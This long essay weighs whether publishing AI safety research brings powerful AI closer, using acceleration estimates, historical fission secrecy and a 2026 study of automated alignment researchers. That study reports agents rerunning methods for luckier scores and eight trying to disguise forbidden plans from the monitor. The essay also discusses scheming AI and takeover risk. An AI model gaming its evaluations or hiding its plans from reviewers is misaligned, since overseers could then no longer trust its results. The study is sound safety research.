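| Christiano's work on RLHF and early language models, 2017–2020 | Progress faster by a few tenths of a percent; powerful AI a few days closer | Christiano | A self-described wild guess about his own work |
| ChatGPT's effect on investment | About $10 billion extra, mostly owed to RLHF | Habryka | A guess, checked against rough guesses about total spending |
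| 2% to 5% more investment in AI | One to two weeks | Christiano | A conversion without a stated model; less than a week if the rise lasts one year |
| ChatGPT release | One to four weeks | Christiano | An overall judgement |
| ChatGPT release | Eight to 16 weeks | Habryka | Depends on a guess that the new money counts three to five times as much |
| H3 and Hyena | Probably not much | Author of *Interpretability Externalities Case Study* | No number; made before Mamba and its descendants |
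| Safety test in the GPT-4 system card, through AutoGPT | A few weeks at most | A forum commenter | From memory; unclear whether it refers to AutoGPT or to powerful AI |
| Step-by-step prompting | "Drastically" slower progress while it was little known | Conjecture | No number, and not safety research |

Nearly all of these estimates are guesses by people who took part in the work or the argument about it. Christiano helped create RLHF and had reason to hope that it did little harm. Habryka had argued for two years that RLHF would help companies sell AI, and ChatGPT seemed to prove him right. Both explained their reasoning and changed or clarified their figures when challenged, which most participants in this debate have not done. But nobody has measured any of these effects, and it is hard to see how anyone could, because we can't observe a world without RLHF to compare with ours.

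The estimates also can't be added together, because those for ChatGPT overlap with those for investment, and some cover one person's work while others cover a whole product. Most date from 2023, before developers trained reasoning models with reinforcement learning and before the largest open models used descendants of Mamba. Later events mostly give reasons to raise the estimates, though by an unknown amount.

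Even if every estimate in the table were right, the table would be a poor guide to how much the next safety finding will speed up AI. People discuss these cases because their effects were visible, so the typical safety paper has probably sped up AI much less. The table would also omit effects inside companies, where a safety team's result may improve the next model without outsiders knowing.

A short record is also weak evidence about rare, large effects, as Hobbhahn and Chan warned about interpretability. Suppose that 100 safety findings have appeared and none has brought powerful AI a year closer. If each finding had a 3% chance of doing so, there would still be about a 5% chance that none of the 100 did, so the record can't firmly rule out a risk of almost 3% per finding. A 3% chance of losing a year is an expected loss of 11 days per finding, which is more than Christiano's guess for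 four years of his own work.

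## Does automating safety research raise the risk?

The best-known cases of accidental acceleration come from research that people did themselves. AI systems now do some safety research, and their work may be more likely than people's to speed up AI. To make a model more honest, an automated researcher reads earlier papers, proposes a change to the model's training, writes the code, runs it and compares the scores. The researcher would follow the same steps to make a model better at programming.

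Automation also weakens the argument that there are too few safety researchers to speed up capabilities much by accident, because a small team can build an automated researcher that thousands of people then run. In the expected-value model, this raises the chance of acceleration, p, and its likely length, d. It may raise the safety benefit, B, as well, so automation doesn't by itself favour secrecy.

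### Anthropic's automated alignment researchers

In August 2026, Chen, Wen and Kirchner, in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, described a study from Anthropic's fellowship programme. They asked whether AI agents could find training methods that correct ten common failures:

| Failure | What the model does wrong |
|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Gives in to the user's stated belief |
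| Jailbreaks | Helps with a harmful request that someone has disguised |
| Prompt injection | Obeys instructions hidden in the data it processes |
| Power seeking | Takes harmful or covert actions to gain an advantage |
| Deception | Says something that contradicts its own belief when under pressure |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that the source doesn't support |
| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group shape what it writes |
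| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information where it shouldn't |
| Reward hacking | Exploits a stand-in for the goal instead of doing what the user wants |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it doesn't know |

For each failure, four agents surveyed the literature. Five other agents, all running on Claude Opus 4.8, then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each chose a method and described it in a short paper before seeing any results. After a monitor approved its code, the agent trained a small open model for about 30 minutes on one processor. A separate program scored the model and posted the result where all five could see it. The rules banned training on test questions or on answers from a stronger model.

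Each failure had three to five benchmarks. On each one, Chen and colleagues measured the share of the gap that the method closed between the untrained model's score and a perfect score. If training raises a score from 60% to 70%, it closes a quarter of the gap. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these shares, which rewards progress on every benchmark. With two benchmarks, a method that closes 40% of one gap and 10% of the other scores 20%, while a method that closes 80% of one and none of the other scores zero.

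For all ten failures, the top method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had not seen. The methods chosen for further testing still worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. They also did better in nearly all audits with Petri, a tool in which one AI model invents situations meant to provoke bad behaviour in another. Using several benchmarks mattered, because when agents worked on prompt injection with only one, their best method closed 71% of the gap on it but only 2% on a second, and did worse than the untrained model on a third.

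The team rejected any method that clearly lowered the model's scores for general knowledge, mathematics or following instructions. This check screened for losses in capability, not the gains that would indicate acceleration. The scores are still somewhat reassuring, because the methods don't look like a way to make much stronger models. Instruction-following scores fell for all ten reported methods, and general knowledge scores were flat or higher for eight.

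### The comparison with human researchers

The team also collected 30 ideas covering seven of the ten failures from 28 people with at least a year's experience in technical AI safety. Each person had up to eight hours per idea. The team then put the ideas into code and tested them in the same way. The best automated method beat the best human idea on all seven failures, and the agents needed 6.4 hours on average to do so.

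The comparison gives the agents an advantage, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The human participants couldn't see their results and try again, while the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 attempts and so partly reflects luck. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both passed the capability check and scored above zero, which suggests that many ideas needed a second try. The participants had worked in the field for an average of two and a half years, and researchers at leading companies might have done better.

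A second experiment gives better evidence of what people can add. The team gave agents a human idea to start from in 30 new runs and let them choose their own direction in another 30, and the two groups did about equally well. The AI model for each agent costs roughly $4 an hour, compared with $150 an hour for the human participants. Five agents working for 48 hours cost about $960, plus the computing power for training. For problems with good benchmarks, having more researchers may soon matter much less than having more benchmarks.

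### What capabilities researchers could take from the study

Chen and colleagues published their system's design, the monitor's rules, an outline of the agents' instructions and detailed examples of the methods. Much of the design would work for capabilities research if someone replaced the safety benchmarks with programming tests. The ban on learning from stronger models would then be unnecessary.

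The team also tested which parts of the system mattered, using sycophancy as the test case. Without the shared forum, the best score fell from 23.3% to 17.1%. Without the literature survey, it fell from 29.4% to 20.7%. Removing internet access made no detectable difference. Each result comes from a single run, but anyone building an automated researcher could use them.

Publishing a design for an automated AI researcher probably makes little difference to the largest companies, because they were already building such systems. OpenAI, for example, aims to have one by March 2028. Smaller developers may gain more from a published design.

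The training methods themselves seem less useful for improving capabilities. The winning method for reducing deception trains the model on pairs of prompts that differ only in whether a planted statement is true. The model learns to correct the false statement and accept the true one. This could make a product more trustworthy and easier to sell, but it does little to help someone design a more capable model.

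Another experiment could speed up AI even if Anthropic kept it secret. The team had Claude Sonnet 5 create training data for a slightly more capable model, an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet had most of its alignment training. In about 60 hours, and with about 2,400 examples, Sonnet 5 raised the model's alignment score on the Petri audit to 65%, close to the released version's 72%. The comparison makes Sonnet 5 look better than it should, because Sonnet 5 was working towards that score. But if such results hold up, a company could finish alignment training sooner and release its next model earlier.

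### Proposals to improve AI judgement

Many alignment problems have no benchmark, and experts may disagree about whether an answer is right. In Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* (February 2026), Ryan Greenblatt and Julian Stastny propose speeding up the development of the skills needed to work on such problems. They consider a company that has little time and may have to let AI systems manage the risks of AI, including the alignment of their own successors.

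Greenblatt and Stastny would hand over safety work to AI systems only slightly more capable than the job requires, because more capable systems are more likely to scheme, or hide their own goals while appearing to cooperate. But even the first systems must reason well about questions without known correct answers, such as which risks to deal with first. Companies have weaker commercial reasons to train this skill than to train programming. Greenblatt and Stastny therefore want the ability to do all safety work to arrive earlier relative to more dangerous abilities.

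One method is to train AI systems on tasks, such as forecasting, that need similar judgement but produce results people can score. Developers could then test which kinds of training carry over to harder questions. Greenblatt and Stastny also suggest asking AI systems to reproduce unpublished research from MIRI and another safety group. Secret findings are useful for this because a model that has never read them can't simply repeat them.

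In Redwood Research's proposal, Greenblatt and Stastny concede that "some general acceleration might be unavoidable". In most circumstances, they don't recommend trying to make AI more useful in general, because success would clearly speed up AI. They would also much rather have more time for safety work than a rushed handover.

A forum writer who broadly agrees with their case points out that it depends heavily on what the company does. Better reasoning reduces the risk of losing control if the company uses it to get by with smaller models. If the company keeps training until a fixed date, or never hands over the work, better reasoning may mainly make a misaligned system more dangerous.

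Wei Dai's proposal, *Increasing AI Strategic Competence as a Safety Approach* (February 2026), aims instead to improve AI systems' strategic judgement, in the hope that they would recognise that improving themselves is too dangerous while they are poor at alignment and philosophy. They might then help people arrange a global pause. Dai earlier wanted to improve AI systems' philosophical ability, but thinks this may be too hard. Strategy has a clearer target, and developers can build on simpler strategic skills that are easier to train.

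Dai warned that making AI systems better at strategy could backfire if they are not aligned, because it would help them take over. One reader replied that plenty of people already understand the danger but can't coordinate the world. Another expected strategic ability to improve anyway as models become more capable. In that case, extra work on it would bring less benefit and cause less acceleration. One suggestion was to build tools that improve the strategic judgement of human groups, which might avoid some of the danger.

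### The reply of July 2026

A forum post in July 2026 argued against proposals of this kind on the grounds that alignment and capabilities research share many bottlenecks. Today's systems judge evidence poorly, handle messy conceptual questions badly and become unreliable when nobody can check the answer. Fixing any of these would probably help researchers in both fields.

A bottleneck shared by safety and capabilities research may slow one field more than the other, so the fact that it is shared doesn't determine whether easing it raises the risk. Suppose that reasoning without an answer key takes up 40% of the time in safety research and 10% in capabilities research, and that a new method halves this time in both. If research alone determines when dangerous AI arrives, and it was three years away, it now arrives 1.8 months sooner. Before then, safety researchers still complete nearly seven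 more months of work, measured at their old pace, than they would have without the method. If the share is 40% in both fields, dangerous AI arrives about seven months sooner and safety researchers complete no more work than before. Anyone whose work the method doesn't speed up, such as a person campaigning for a pause, then has about seven months less to do it.

The author also doubts that anyone can improve a narrow skill without improving others. Training models on logic problems has improved their scores on unrelated mathematics tests, and step-by-step prompting looked like a modest trick before it led to reasoning models. The author accepts that philosophical skill might help alignment more than capabilities. But a method for improving it might also improve messy reasoning in general, or other people might adapt the method to do so. The author would reconsider if someone showed that a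 narrow skill could be improved in language models by a method that didn't work for other skills.

The post's other main objection is that trust in AI systems may be harder to achieve than ability. Before people hand alignment research to these systems, they need to know that the systems are good at it and will do it honestly. The author expects ability to improve as models grow, but sees no reliable cure even for ordinary problems such as sycophancy. Working directly on alignment therefore seems at least as useful in preparing for the handover, with less risk of speeding up AI.

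Anthropic's August study provides some evidence for this worry. Chen and colleagues confirmed cheating in 39 of 1,601 methods. In most of these cases, an agent reran the same method hoping for a luckier score, but in eight an agent tried to disguise a forbidden plan from the reviewer. None of the methods the team reported came from cheating. The monitors could compare an agent's code with written rules, but they would have much less to check in research on an open philosophical question.

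The July post also argues that some supporters are inconsistent, though its author has heard their argument only a few times. These supporters say that better conceptual reasoning is within reach because companies are ignoring it. But when someone raises side effects, they answer that outsiders could hardly speed companies up, because companies have spent billions on AI agents and already made the easy gains. These claims conflict if the two fields need the same skill, since easy progress for one would then mean easy progress for the other.

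Supporters can avoid the contradiction by denying that the fields overlap much, perhaps arguing that companies neglect conceptual reasoning because it does little for capabilities research. But if companies neglect it because progress is hard to measure, as Greenblatt and Stastny's account partly suggests, it could still be very useful to them. Greenblatt and Stastny don't contradict themselves, since they openly accept some acceleration. The post's author isn't sure that such work does more harm than good, but considers it an unnecessary risk when other projects look equally promising.

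### Which field will speed up first?

*Will we get automated alignment research before an AI Takeoff?* (January 2026) predicts that AI will make most areas of capabilities research ten times as fast before it does the same for safety research. The forecast covers the order of the two speedups but not their dates.

Its author compared five areas of safety research with five of capabilities research. Each area received a score from 1 to 10 on seven factors, with higher scores for areas that AI could speed up more easily. The author combined personal judgements with ratings from three AI models, giving the personal judgements more weight. The two most heavily weighted factors were how clearly researchers can tell success from failure, and how little their progress depends on computing power. The others were:

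- the length of tasks;
- the need for new insight;
- the supply of data;
- the risk of sabotage by scheming AI;
- companies' incentives to automate the work.

| Safety research | Score | Capabilities research | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests for dangerous capabilities | 5.93 | Software that turns models into agents | 7.35 |
| Controlling AI that may be misaligned | 5.78 | Efficiency of training and use | 7.09 |
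| Interpretability | 5.53 | Producing and selecting training data | 6.22 |
| Supervising advanced AI | 4.76 | Training after the first stage | 6.21 |
| Alignment theory | 4.04 | Better methods for pre-training | 5.37 |
| **Average** | **5.21** | **Average** | **6.45** |

The author spent about a week on the forecast and calls it highly uncertain, especially the weights. The two factors with the largest weights have opposite effects. Capabilities research has much clearer measures of success, but it needs more computing power, which extra AI researchers can't supply. Doubling the weight on computing power would shrink the gap between the averages from 1.24 points to about 0.14. The scores also don't show how long one field would stay ahead, and a large advance in AI might speed up both at nearly the same time.

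One commenter expected capabilities research to lose some of its advantage. Once AI can do week-long tasks, developers may need a week to test whether a new version is better, while many safety questions could still be studied with short experiments. Chen and colleagues fear instead that safety researchers would need many long runs, because the worst failures may appear only after an AI agent has worked for days.

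The forecast is a reason to start automating safety research now, even at some risk. Its author recommends making more safety problems measurable, which is how the August study made progress. The author also suggests letting safety researchers use each new model for a month before capabilities researchers get it. Anthropic's experimental 14-day wait is a shorter delay of this kind.

### What to release

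Results are usually the safest thing for an organisation to publish about its automated safety research. For example, a report that agents reduced deception on unseen tests, and cheated in 2% of cases, helps outsiders decide how far to trust such systems. It also shows that automation works, but the leading companies already believe that.

The training methods are the next safest to publish, at least for failures like those in the August study. Any developer can use them to make its own models safer, so publishing them openly brings a large benefit. The organisation should still check for capability gains with Hendrycks's before-and-after test.

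Tools are riskier because they can serve almost any research goal. The January forecast's author is most enthusiastic about building them and thinks they would help safety far more than capabilities, despite a significant risk of acceleration. They are more likely to favour safety if safety researchers are the main users. An organisation could share the complete system under controlled access, or run it for outsiders who send in a safety problem and receive a training method. Neither would help much if rivals already have equally good systems.

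Methods and training tasks that improve reasoning without an answer key need the most caution, because this skill may be what capabilities researchers lack. According to the July post, even vague details may be enough for others to reproduce a technique. Publishing a benchmark for the skill can also be risky, because once automated researchers can work towards almost any score, it gives every developer a target to train for. An organisation that has no safe way to use a method for improving this skill has good reason not to develop it.

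The July post recommends that people who do such dual-use research seek strong outside criticism, in public unless the idea itself is dangerous, and decide in advance how they will handle dangerous findings. A team could commit to pausing publication if a method raises scores on general reasoning tests by more than a set amount, and name the outsiders who would then review it. If the team waits until it has a striking result, it will be judging the danger when it has the most to gain from publishing.

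Automation makes such rules more necessary, because people can't carefully review 1,601 methods one at a time. It also offers a way to apply the rules. In Chen and colleagues' system, each agent had to describe its method before training began, and a monitor checked the description against the code. A similar monitor could check each method for likely uses in capabilities research and send doubtful cases to a person before the other agents see them.

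## What does earlier arrival cost?

Two people can agree that a safety finding has a 20% chance of speeding up AI by a month and still disagree about publishing it. In the expected-value model, c is the harm from each month of earlier arrival, and the worked example sets c at 1 and the safety benefit at 0.2. With the same benefit, someone who puts c at 3 expects publication to do 0.6 units of harm and keeps the finding secret, while someone who puts c at 0.25 expects 0.05 units and publishes. They disagree about how much good people could do with the extra month, and better evidence about past acceleration wouldn't settle that.

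### Work that extra researchers can't shorten

In *A note about differential technological development*, Nate Soares explains why losing time might do great harm. He supposes that aligning an AGI takes 1,000 person-years of research. Of these, 900 consist of five-year pieces that different people can work on at the same time, so 180 people could finish them in five years. The other 100 consist of four pieces that each take 25 years however many people are hired, because every step depends on the one before.

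The four long pieces of work take 25 years each, so if AGI is 26 years away, researchers have a year to spare. If a project completes all 900 person-years of divisible work but also brings AGI two years closer, AGI arrives after 24 years, when each long piece still needs another year. Researchers then fail despite having done 996 of the 1,000 person-years.

Soares uses this model to argue against people who defend their work by saying that it helps alignment more than capabilities. They treat alignment progress as a single quantity, so that two units of it can make up for one unit of capabilities progress. Soares thinks they usually gain divisible work but lose serial time, which is scarcer.

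He thinks the work of studying how existing models behave can mostly be divided, because many people can make observations at once, while finding the right concepts for thinking about minds is mostly serial. He doubts that anyone could have produced something like general relativity without years of concentrated thought, and he notes that a field sometimes needs a new generation to see past the last one's flawed ideas. If alignment needs three rounds of this, they won't fit into five years, however many researchers join.

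In the model, all the harm comes from losing the second year, which leaves researchers with less than the 25 years they need. When the arrival date is uncertain, the harm is spread more evenly across the lost time. If AGI is equally likely to arrive at any time between 10 and 40 years from now, researchers have a 50% chance of getting their 25 years, and each lost month reduces that chance by about 0.28 percentage points.

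The model assumes that alignment needs long serial steps, that somebody is working on them, and that better AI can't shorten them. One reader questioned the first assumption, pointing out that engineering can go much faster with more people, as it does in wartime. Another replied that alignment hasn't reached the engineering stage, because nobody yet knows how to do it even in principle. A third argued that researchers may need the results of work that can be divided among many people to decide which long project to pursue.

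Building AGI may also involve serial steps. If so, a safety finding that only saves capabilities researchers work they could have done in parallel might not bring AGI closer. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* describes how serial steps could slow or even prevent an explosion in AI progress after AI systems take over AI research. It also suggests that these systems could improve their research judgement much faster than people can, which might shorten serial work in both safety and capabilities research.

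Soares doesn't oppose all alignment research that might advance capabilities. He is more positive about agent foundations because he thinks it makes serial progress, but he asks its researchers not to publish large advances that are especially likely to bring AGI closer. In the comments on *A note about differential technological development*, he adds that a research organisation does less damage if it commits to not advancing the public frontier.

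### Time close to dangerous systems

Paul Christiano thinks most useful safety work will happen when AI systems are close to being dangerous, because researchers will then be able to study deception and similar failures in systems that show them, and more people will take the problem seriously. In 2023 he guessed that most of the safety community's work at the time was less than a tenth as valuable as work done closer to a catastrophe.

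Christiano also argues that faster progress now leads to slower progress later. Developers can quickly copy a good training method, but need years to build chip factories, train engineers and raise money. If they neglect an easy improvement today, they build up an "overhang" of unused potential that they can exploit suddenly once they notice it. He would rather the first training runs for transformative AI cost $10 billion than $1 billion, because a developer already spending heavily has less room to speed up.

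Suppose a discovery makes AI a year more advanced today, but slower progress later gives back half a year. If a later year is worth twice as much as a year now, the gain cancels the loss. More generally, if r is the share of lost time that comes back and k is the value of later time relative to time now, losing a month now amounts to a net loss of 1 − r·k months.

For software that turns language models into agents, Christiano put r at about 0.5 but was open to anything from 0 to 0.9. With k = 2, losing a month could then mean anything from a net loss of one month to a net gain of 0.8 months. His estimate doesn't apply to AI progress in general, because if every kind of progress speeds up by a day, powerful AI arrives a day sooner and no time comes back. He expects more time to come back after advances in software than after advances in chips.

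A commenter from the research group AI Impacts thought Christiano was probably right but urged caution. In the group's preliminary, unpublished data on AI and other technologies, large advances didn't seem to slow later progress. *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* objects that removing an overhang means discovering capabilities sooner. One of its readers added that removing an overhang is clearly good only if developers would have removed it anyway and the early demonstration doesn't attract more investment or lead to further discoveries. ChatGPT is an example of a demonstration that attracted investment.

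In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) oppose racing but describe a related argument, that advanced systems give alignment researchers something realistic to study and can do some of the research. If alignment can't progress without such systems, slowing AI development slows alignment too, so the extra time is worth less.

Soares is right if a long chain of conceptual work remains and AI can't do it quickly. Christiano is right if researchers can learn most of what they need from nearly dangerous systems, and if progress then slows enough to give them time to learn it. Soares expects them to have a handful of years at that stage, at best. Carlsmith, the philosopher who joined Anthropic, expects AI to do much of the alignment research but points out that it will still need time.

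Christiano's argument gives less support to acceleration in 2026 than it did when he worked on RLHF. In 2023, he already thought faster progress had probably been harmful on balance since about the time of GPT-3. If time becomes more valuable as AI becomes more dangerous, losing a month now does more harm than losing one did in 2018, and there is less time left to make it up.

### Laws, inspections and agreements

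Some protective work depends more on calendar time than on research. A legislature has to draft a law, hear objections and vote, and a regulator then has to hire people who can enforce it. To check how companies use large amounts of computing power, governments need to agree on what inspectors may see, and engineers need time to install and test the equipment. AI can help write the documents, but it can't give a government's consent or make two rival countries trust each other.

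Carlsmith thinks domestic regulation is easier to achieve than international restraint. He would ban dangerous AI development until a neutral third party had certified that it met clear safety standards. He cites the Chemical Weapons Convention and the inspectors of the International Atomic Energy Agency as precedents for agreements between countries. Advanced AI also depends on large numbers of chips from a specialised supply chain, which governments could control.

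He uses an example to show what an agreement could achieve. Suppose the risk of extinction is 50% if your country rushes to build superintelligence first, 60% if its rival does, and 10% if both go slowly. If the rival is going to rush, you have a reason to rush too. But if the rival holds back, rushing adds 40 percentage points of risk, which may be far more than winning is worth. Both countries may therefore choose to go slowly if each believes the other will. They need time to build that confidence, and acceleration leaves them less time to do it.

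Christiano expects extra time for policy to become more valuable as AI improves, because governments respond to what AI can visibly do. In 2023 he thought a day for policy work was worth far more than two days had been a few years earlier. But later time is useful only if AI advances slowly enough for governments to respond. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* warns that automated research could bring extremely fast progress even without more hardware, so policy and technical safeguards would have to be ready beforehand. In that case, an extra month would be more useful to a treaty negotiator before automation than after it.

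But more time doesn't guarantee good policy. Carlsmith worries that international restraint could concentrate power or give authoritarian governments an advantage, and that badly designed rules could cause a backlash without making AI safer.

### The cost of waiting

Delay also means that people wait longer for the benefits of AI. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) compares developing superintelligence to having a risky operation for a fatal disease. About 170,000 people die every day, and a superintelligence that did what people wanted might cure diseases and reverse ageing.

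Bostrom's first model compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. People alive today have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligence gave everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, they could expect about 1,400 more years. If the launch has a probability x of killing everyone, it increases life expectancy when (1 − x) × 1,400 is greater than 40, or when x is below about 97%. If superintelligence extended the average remaining life only from 40 to 60 years, x would have to be below about 33%.

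His next model lets people wait while safety work reduces the risk. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* gives these delays as the ones that maximise life expectancy:

| Yearly fall in the risk | Initial risk 5% | Initial risk 20% | Initial risk 50% | Initial risk 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | None | None | 14.3 years |
| 10% | None | 8.1 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 6.8 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
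| 90% | 8.2 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

The yearly falls are relative, so if the risk is 20%, a 10% fall from waiting a year lowers it by two percentage points, to 18%. But in the model 2.5% of people also die each year, and 80% of them would have survived the launch. Waiting a year therefore takes the chance of a much longer life from 2% of people, so at a risk of around 20% the gain and loss are almost equal.

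The best delay before launching superintelligence depends heavily on how people value their future lives. For an initial risk of 20% that falls by 10% a year, it is 8.1 months. If people discount future years at 3%, it rises to 2.6 years. If life after superintelligence is also twice as good, the best choice is to launch at once. If each extra year of life is worth less than the one before, the best delay is 1.1 years.

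The models probably overstate the harm of short delays. Bostrom cites 170,000 deaths a day, which is about 0.8% of the world's population a year and less than a third of the death rate he assumes. The rate for people alive today will rise as they age, but in the first few years of a delay, far fewer of them would die than the models imply.

Bostrom expects safety work to go fastest just after developers build an AGI but before they deploy it widely, because researchers can then examine the real system. In many of his scenarios, the best plan is therefore to reach AGI quickly and then pause for months or a few years. This plan fits Christiano's view that later time is more valuable, but it works only if developers actually pause. Bostrom warns that a badly designed pause could push development into secret programmes or build up an overhang.

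Bostrom's analysis in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* counts only people who are alive today. Counting the future generations that extinction would prevent could justify a much longer wait. In a discussion of the paper, Bostrom said he would not argue that counting only existing people is correct, though it might be part of a better view. He also says his models don't by themselves support any particular policy.

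One critic compared accepting a 97% risk to killing 97% of humanity so that the other 3% could live much longer. Bostrom replied that the first model shows only when launching increases life expectancy, not which risks are acceptable, and that letting technology advance may differ morally from deliberately killing people. The critic answered that the later models have the same problem. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 5% a year, the best time to launch under the basic model with waiting is when the risk is still 32%. Even on a wider view, the acceptable risk may not be zero. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* found that risks of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity, and that selfish actors should accept even higher ones.

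### What a week is worth

The developers and employees who called for a slower pace in 2026 evidently think extra time is worth a sacrifice. Anthropic, for example, is giving up at least six weeks of pre-training. If 14 papers each have a 10% chance of speeding up AI by a month, the expected total speedup is also about six weeks.

However, a delay at one company differs from acceleration across the field. When Anthropic waits, its rivals can continue, so the most advanced AI may arrive almost as early as it would have otherwise. A publication can speed up all of them at once. But Anthropic chose when to wait and what to do with the time, so six weeks of planned security work before a new model may achieve more than six weeks gained at random.

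If a year of safety work reduces the risk of catastrophe from 20% to 18%, a week of it reduces the risk by about 0.04 percentage points. Suppose that the year's progress comes from 1,000 equally useful papers, and that each would contribute nothing if it were kept secret. A paper that brought AI forward by a week would then have to reduce the risk as much as about 19 average papers to make up for the lost time. An average paper would do more good than harm only if it brought AI forward by less than about nine hours. The acceleration from a typical paper may well be smaller than that.

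This calculation treats safety progress and time as interchangeable, which Soares disputes. If the field lacks serial time, even 19 papers of work that can be split among researchers can't replace the lost week. If Christiano is right that some of the lost week is regained later, when time is more valuable, one good paper might be enough.

Publication can also reduce the time available for safety work without changing when the first dangerous system arrives. Carlsmith describes how a developer that is ahead of its rivals can "burn a lead" by slowing down to work on safety. If the leader is three months ahead and publishes a finding that speeds up its rivals by one month, it can pause for only two months before they catch up. A leading company that plans to pause therefore has a stronger reason for secrecy than one that plans to keep going.

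An effective agreement on pacing would weaken the case for secrecy. Under common limits like those Pachocki proposed, a published finding might help developers reach the limit sooner, but they would still have to wait there until their safety work met the agreed milestone. Sharing safety findings could then shorten the wait without making the next step more dangerous, if the milestone really measured safety and every leading developer kept to the limit.

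## Can findings be held back?

Until developers agree on limits and keep to them, a laboratory that doesn't want to speed up its rivals has to keep its findings from them. Secrecy and controlled access are useful only for the delay they cause, because rivals may make the same discovery themselves, see a leaked document, hire someone who knows the secret or work it out from a hint.

Suppose each month rivals have a 5% chance of making the discovery themselves, a 2% chance of getting it through a leak and a 3% chance of hiring someone who tells them. The finding then stays secret for about ten months on average. If the laboratory could stop every leak and keep all its staff, the average would rise to 20 months. But if many groups were working on the same problem and the monthly chance of rediscovery were 20%, the same measures would only raise the average from about four months to five. Secrecy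 therefore delays rivals most when few others are working on the problem.

### The attempt to keep fission secret

The physicist Leó Szilárd thought of a nuclear chain reaction in 1933, after fleeing Nazi Germany. If a neutron could make an atom release two more neutrons, those could do the same to other atoms, and the reaction might grow into an explosion. In 1935 he proposed that nuclear physicists in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries share dangerous results only with one another. Britain's leading physicists thought the reaction unworkable and disliked secrecy. In Grace's *Interview with Alex Wellerstein*, Wellerstein, a historian of nuclear secrecy, says their doubts were reasonable because Szilárd didn't know which atoms would behave this way and had no experiments to support him.

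By January 1939 physicists knew that a neutron could split a uranium atom, but not whether the split released enough new neutrons to continue the reaction. Szilárd asked Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University in New York, to keep fission work secret. Fermi replied "Nuts!", according to the historian Spencer Weart's *Scientists with a secret* (1976), which reconstructs these events from the participants' papers and interviews.

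In early February, Szilárd wrote to Frédéric Joliot, whose team in Paris was working on the same question. He warned that a bomb might be possible and promised to send a cable if physicists in New York agreed to stop publishing. Two days later Fermi also wrote to Joliot, but did not mention secrecy. No cable had come by March, when the French team published its finding that splitting uranium releases neutrons.

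The Columbia physicists had just found the same thing. Szilárd and Edward Teller outvoted Fermi, who reluctantly asked the *Physical Review* to delay their papers. When news of the French paper arrived, Fermi thought there was no secret left to keep. Szilárd pointed out that nobody had yet published the number of neutrons per fission, which would determine whether a chain reaction was possible.

Szilárd and his friends then proposed a form of controlled access. Physicists would still send papers to journals, to prove who had made each discovery first, but the journals would not print them. Laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark would exchange the manuscripts privately. Two prominent British physicists and a competing group in Washington agreed to the plan. Niels Bohr went along with it, although he doubted that important results would stay secret.

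Joliot's team refused, partly because a news report had wrongly suggested that Americans had already published the main result. The French also doubted that everyone would keep to an agreement that seemed to come from two refugees, and feared losing credit and funding to those who broke it. They expected copies to reach Germany and the Soviet Union anyway. The Columbia physicists then gave up and let the *Physical Review* print their papers. On 22 April the French published an estimate of three to four neutrons per fission (the true figure is about 2.5).

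The French estimate convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was a real possibility. Scientists in Britain and Germany alerted their governments, which began to support research, and the Soviet Union may have reacted similarly. One group's refusal had defeated the plan, an example of the unilateralist's curse. According to Weart, only the Paris and Columbia groups were doing this kind of experiment at the time, so an agreement between them might have gained a useful delay.

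### The graphite measurement

After war broke out in September 1939, scientists in Britain, France and Germany stopped publishing on fission, but the Americans mostly continued. In early 1940, Szilárd held back his own paper on how to build a reactor. He then turned to Fermi and Herbert Anderson's measurement of graphite, a form of carbon.

A reactor that runs on natural uranium needs a material to slow its neutrons down without absorbing many of them. Fermi and Anderson found that carbon absorbed very few. When Szilárd asked them not to publish the result, Fermi lost his temper, but a senior colleague, George Pegram, eventually persuaded him to keep it secret.

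Szilárd also persuaded Louis Turner of Princeton to delay a paper that pointed the way to plutonium, the easiest route to a bomb. But in June 1940 two physicists at Berkeley published the first step of that route because they hadn't seen its connection with fission. Researchers who are willing to withhold a dangerous finding can't do so if they don't recognise what it reveals.

The Berkeley paper caused protests. Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, had already begun asking journal editors to send him papers on fission before printing them. His committee let harmless papers through and shared sensitive ones with a limited number of researchers. Breit expected to publish the withheld papers later with their original dates, so that their writers would still get credit. Within a few weeks the committee controlled the publication of fission research throughout the United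 States, without government involvement.

Historians disagree about how much the secrecy over graphite achieved. In January 1941 Walther Bothe and Peter Jensen measured German graphite and concluded that it absorbed too many neutrons. *Piles of piles* (2020) gives the usual account, in which Bothe's mistake left Germany dependent on heavy water from Norway, a supply that Allied bombers and commandos repeatedly disrupted. Weart thinks publishing the American figure might conceivably have changed the course of the war by showing the Germans that carbon could work.

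*Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations* (Park, Herzele and Koeth, 2024) disputes this account of Bothe's mistake. Werner Heisenberg predicted in 1939 that carbon would absorb very few neutrons, and Fermi later measured the same figure. Bothe's graphite really did absorb too many, because it contained boron. By the paper's corrected figures, its impurity level, measured as the equivalent amount of boron, was two to five times that of the American grades.

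The German army knew about the boron by February 1942, but thought purer carbon was practically impossible to make. Coke, the raw material for graphite, was also scarce, and the steel industry needed it. The Americans nearly gave up on graphite too. They succeeded after finding exceptionally pure coke at an oil company in Pennsylvania and heating the graphite to higher temperatures.

If this account is right, the secret measurement was only a small part of what Germany lacked. Bothe might have learned sooner from Fermi's figure that the problem was his sample rather than carbon itself, but Germany would still have needed purer graphite.

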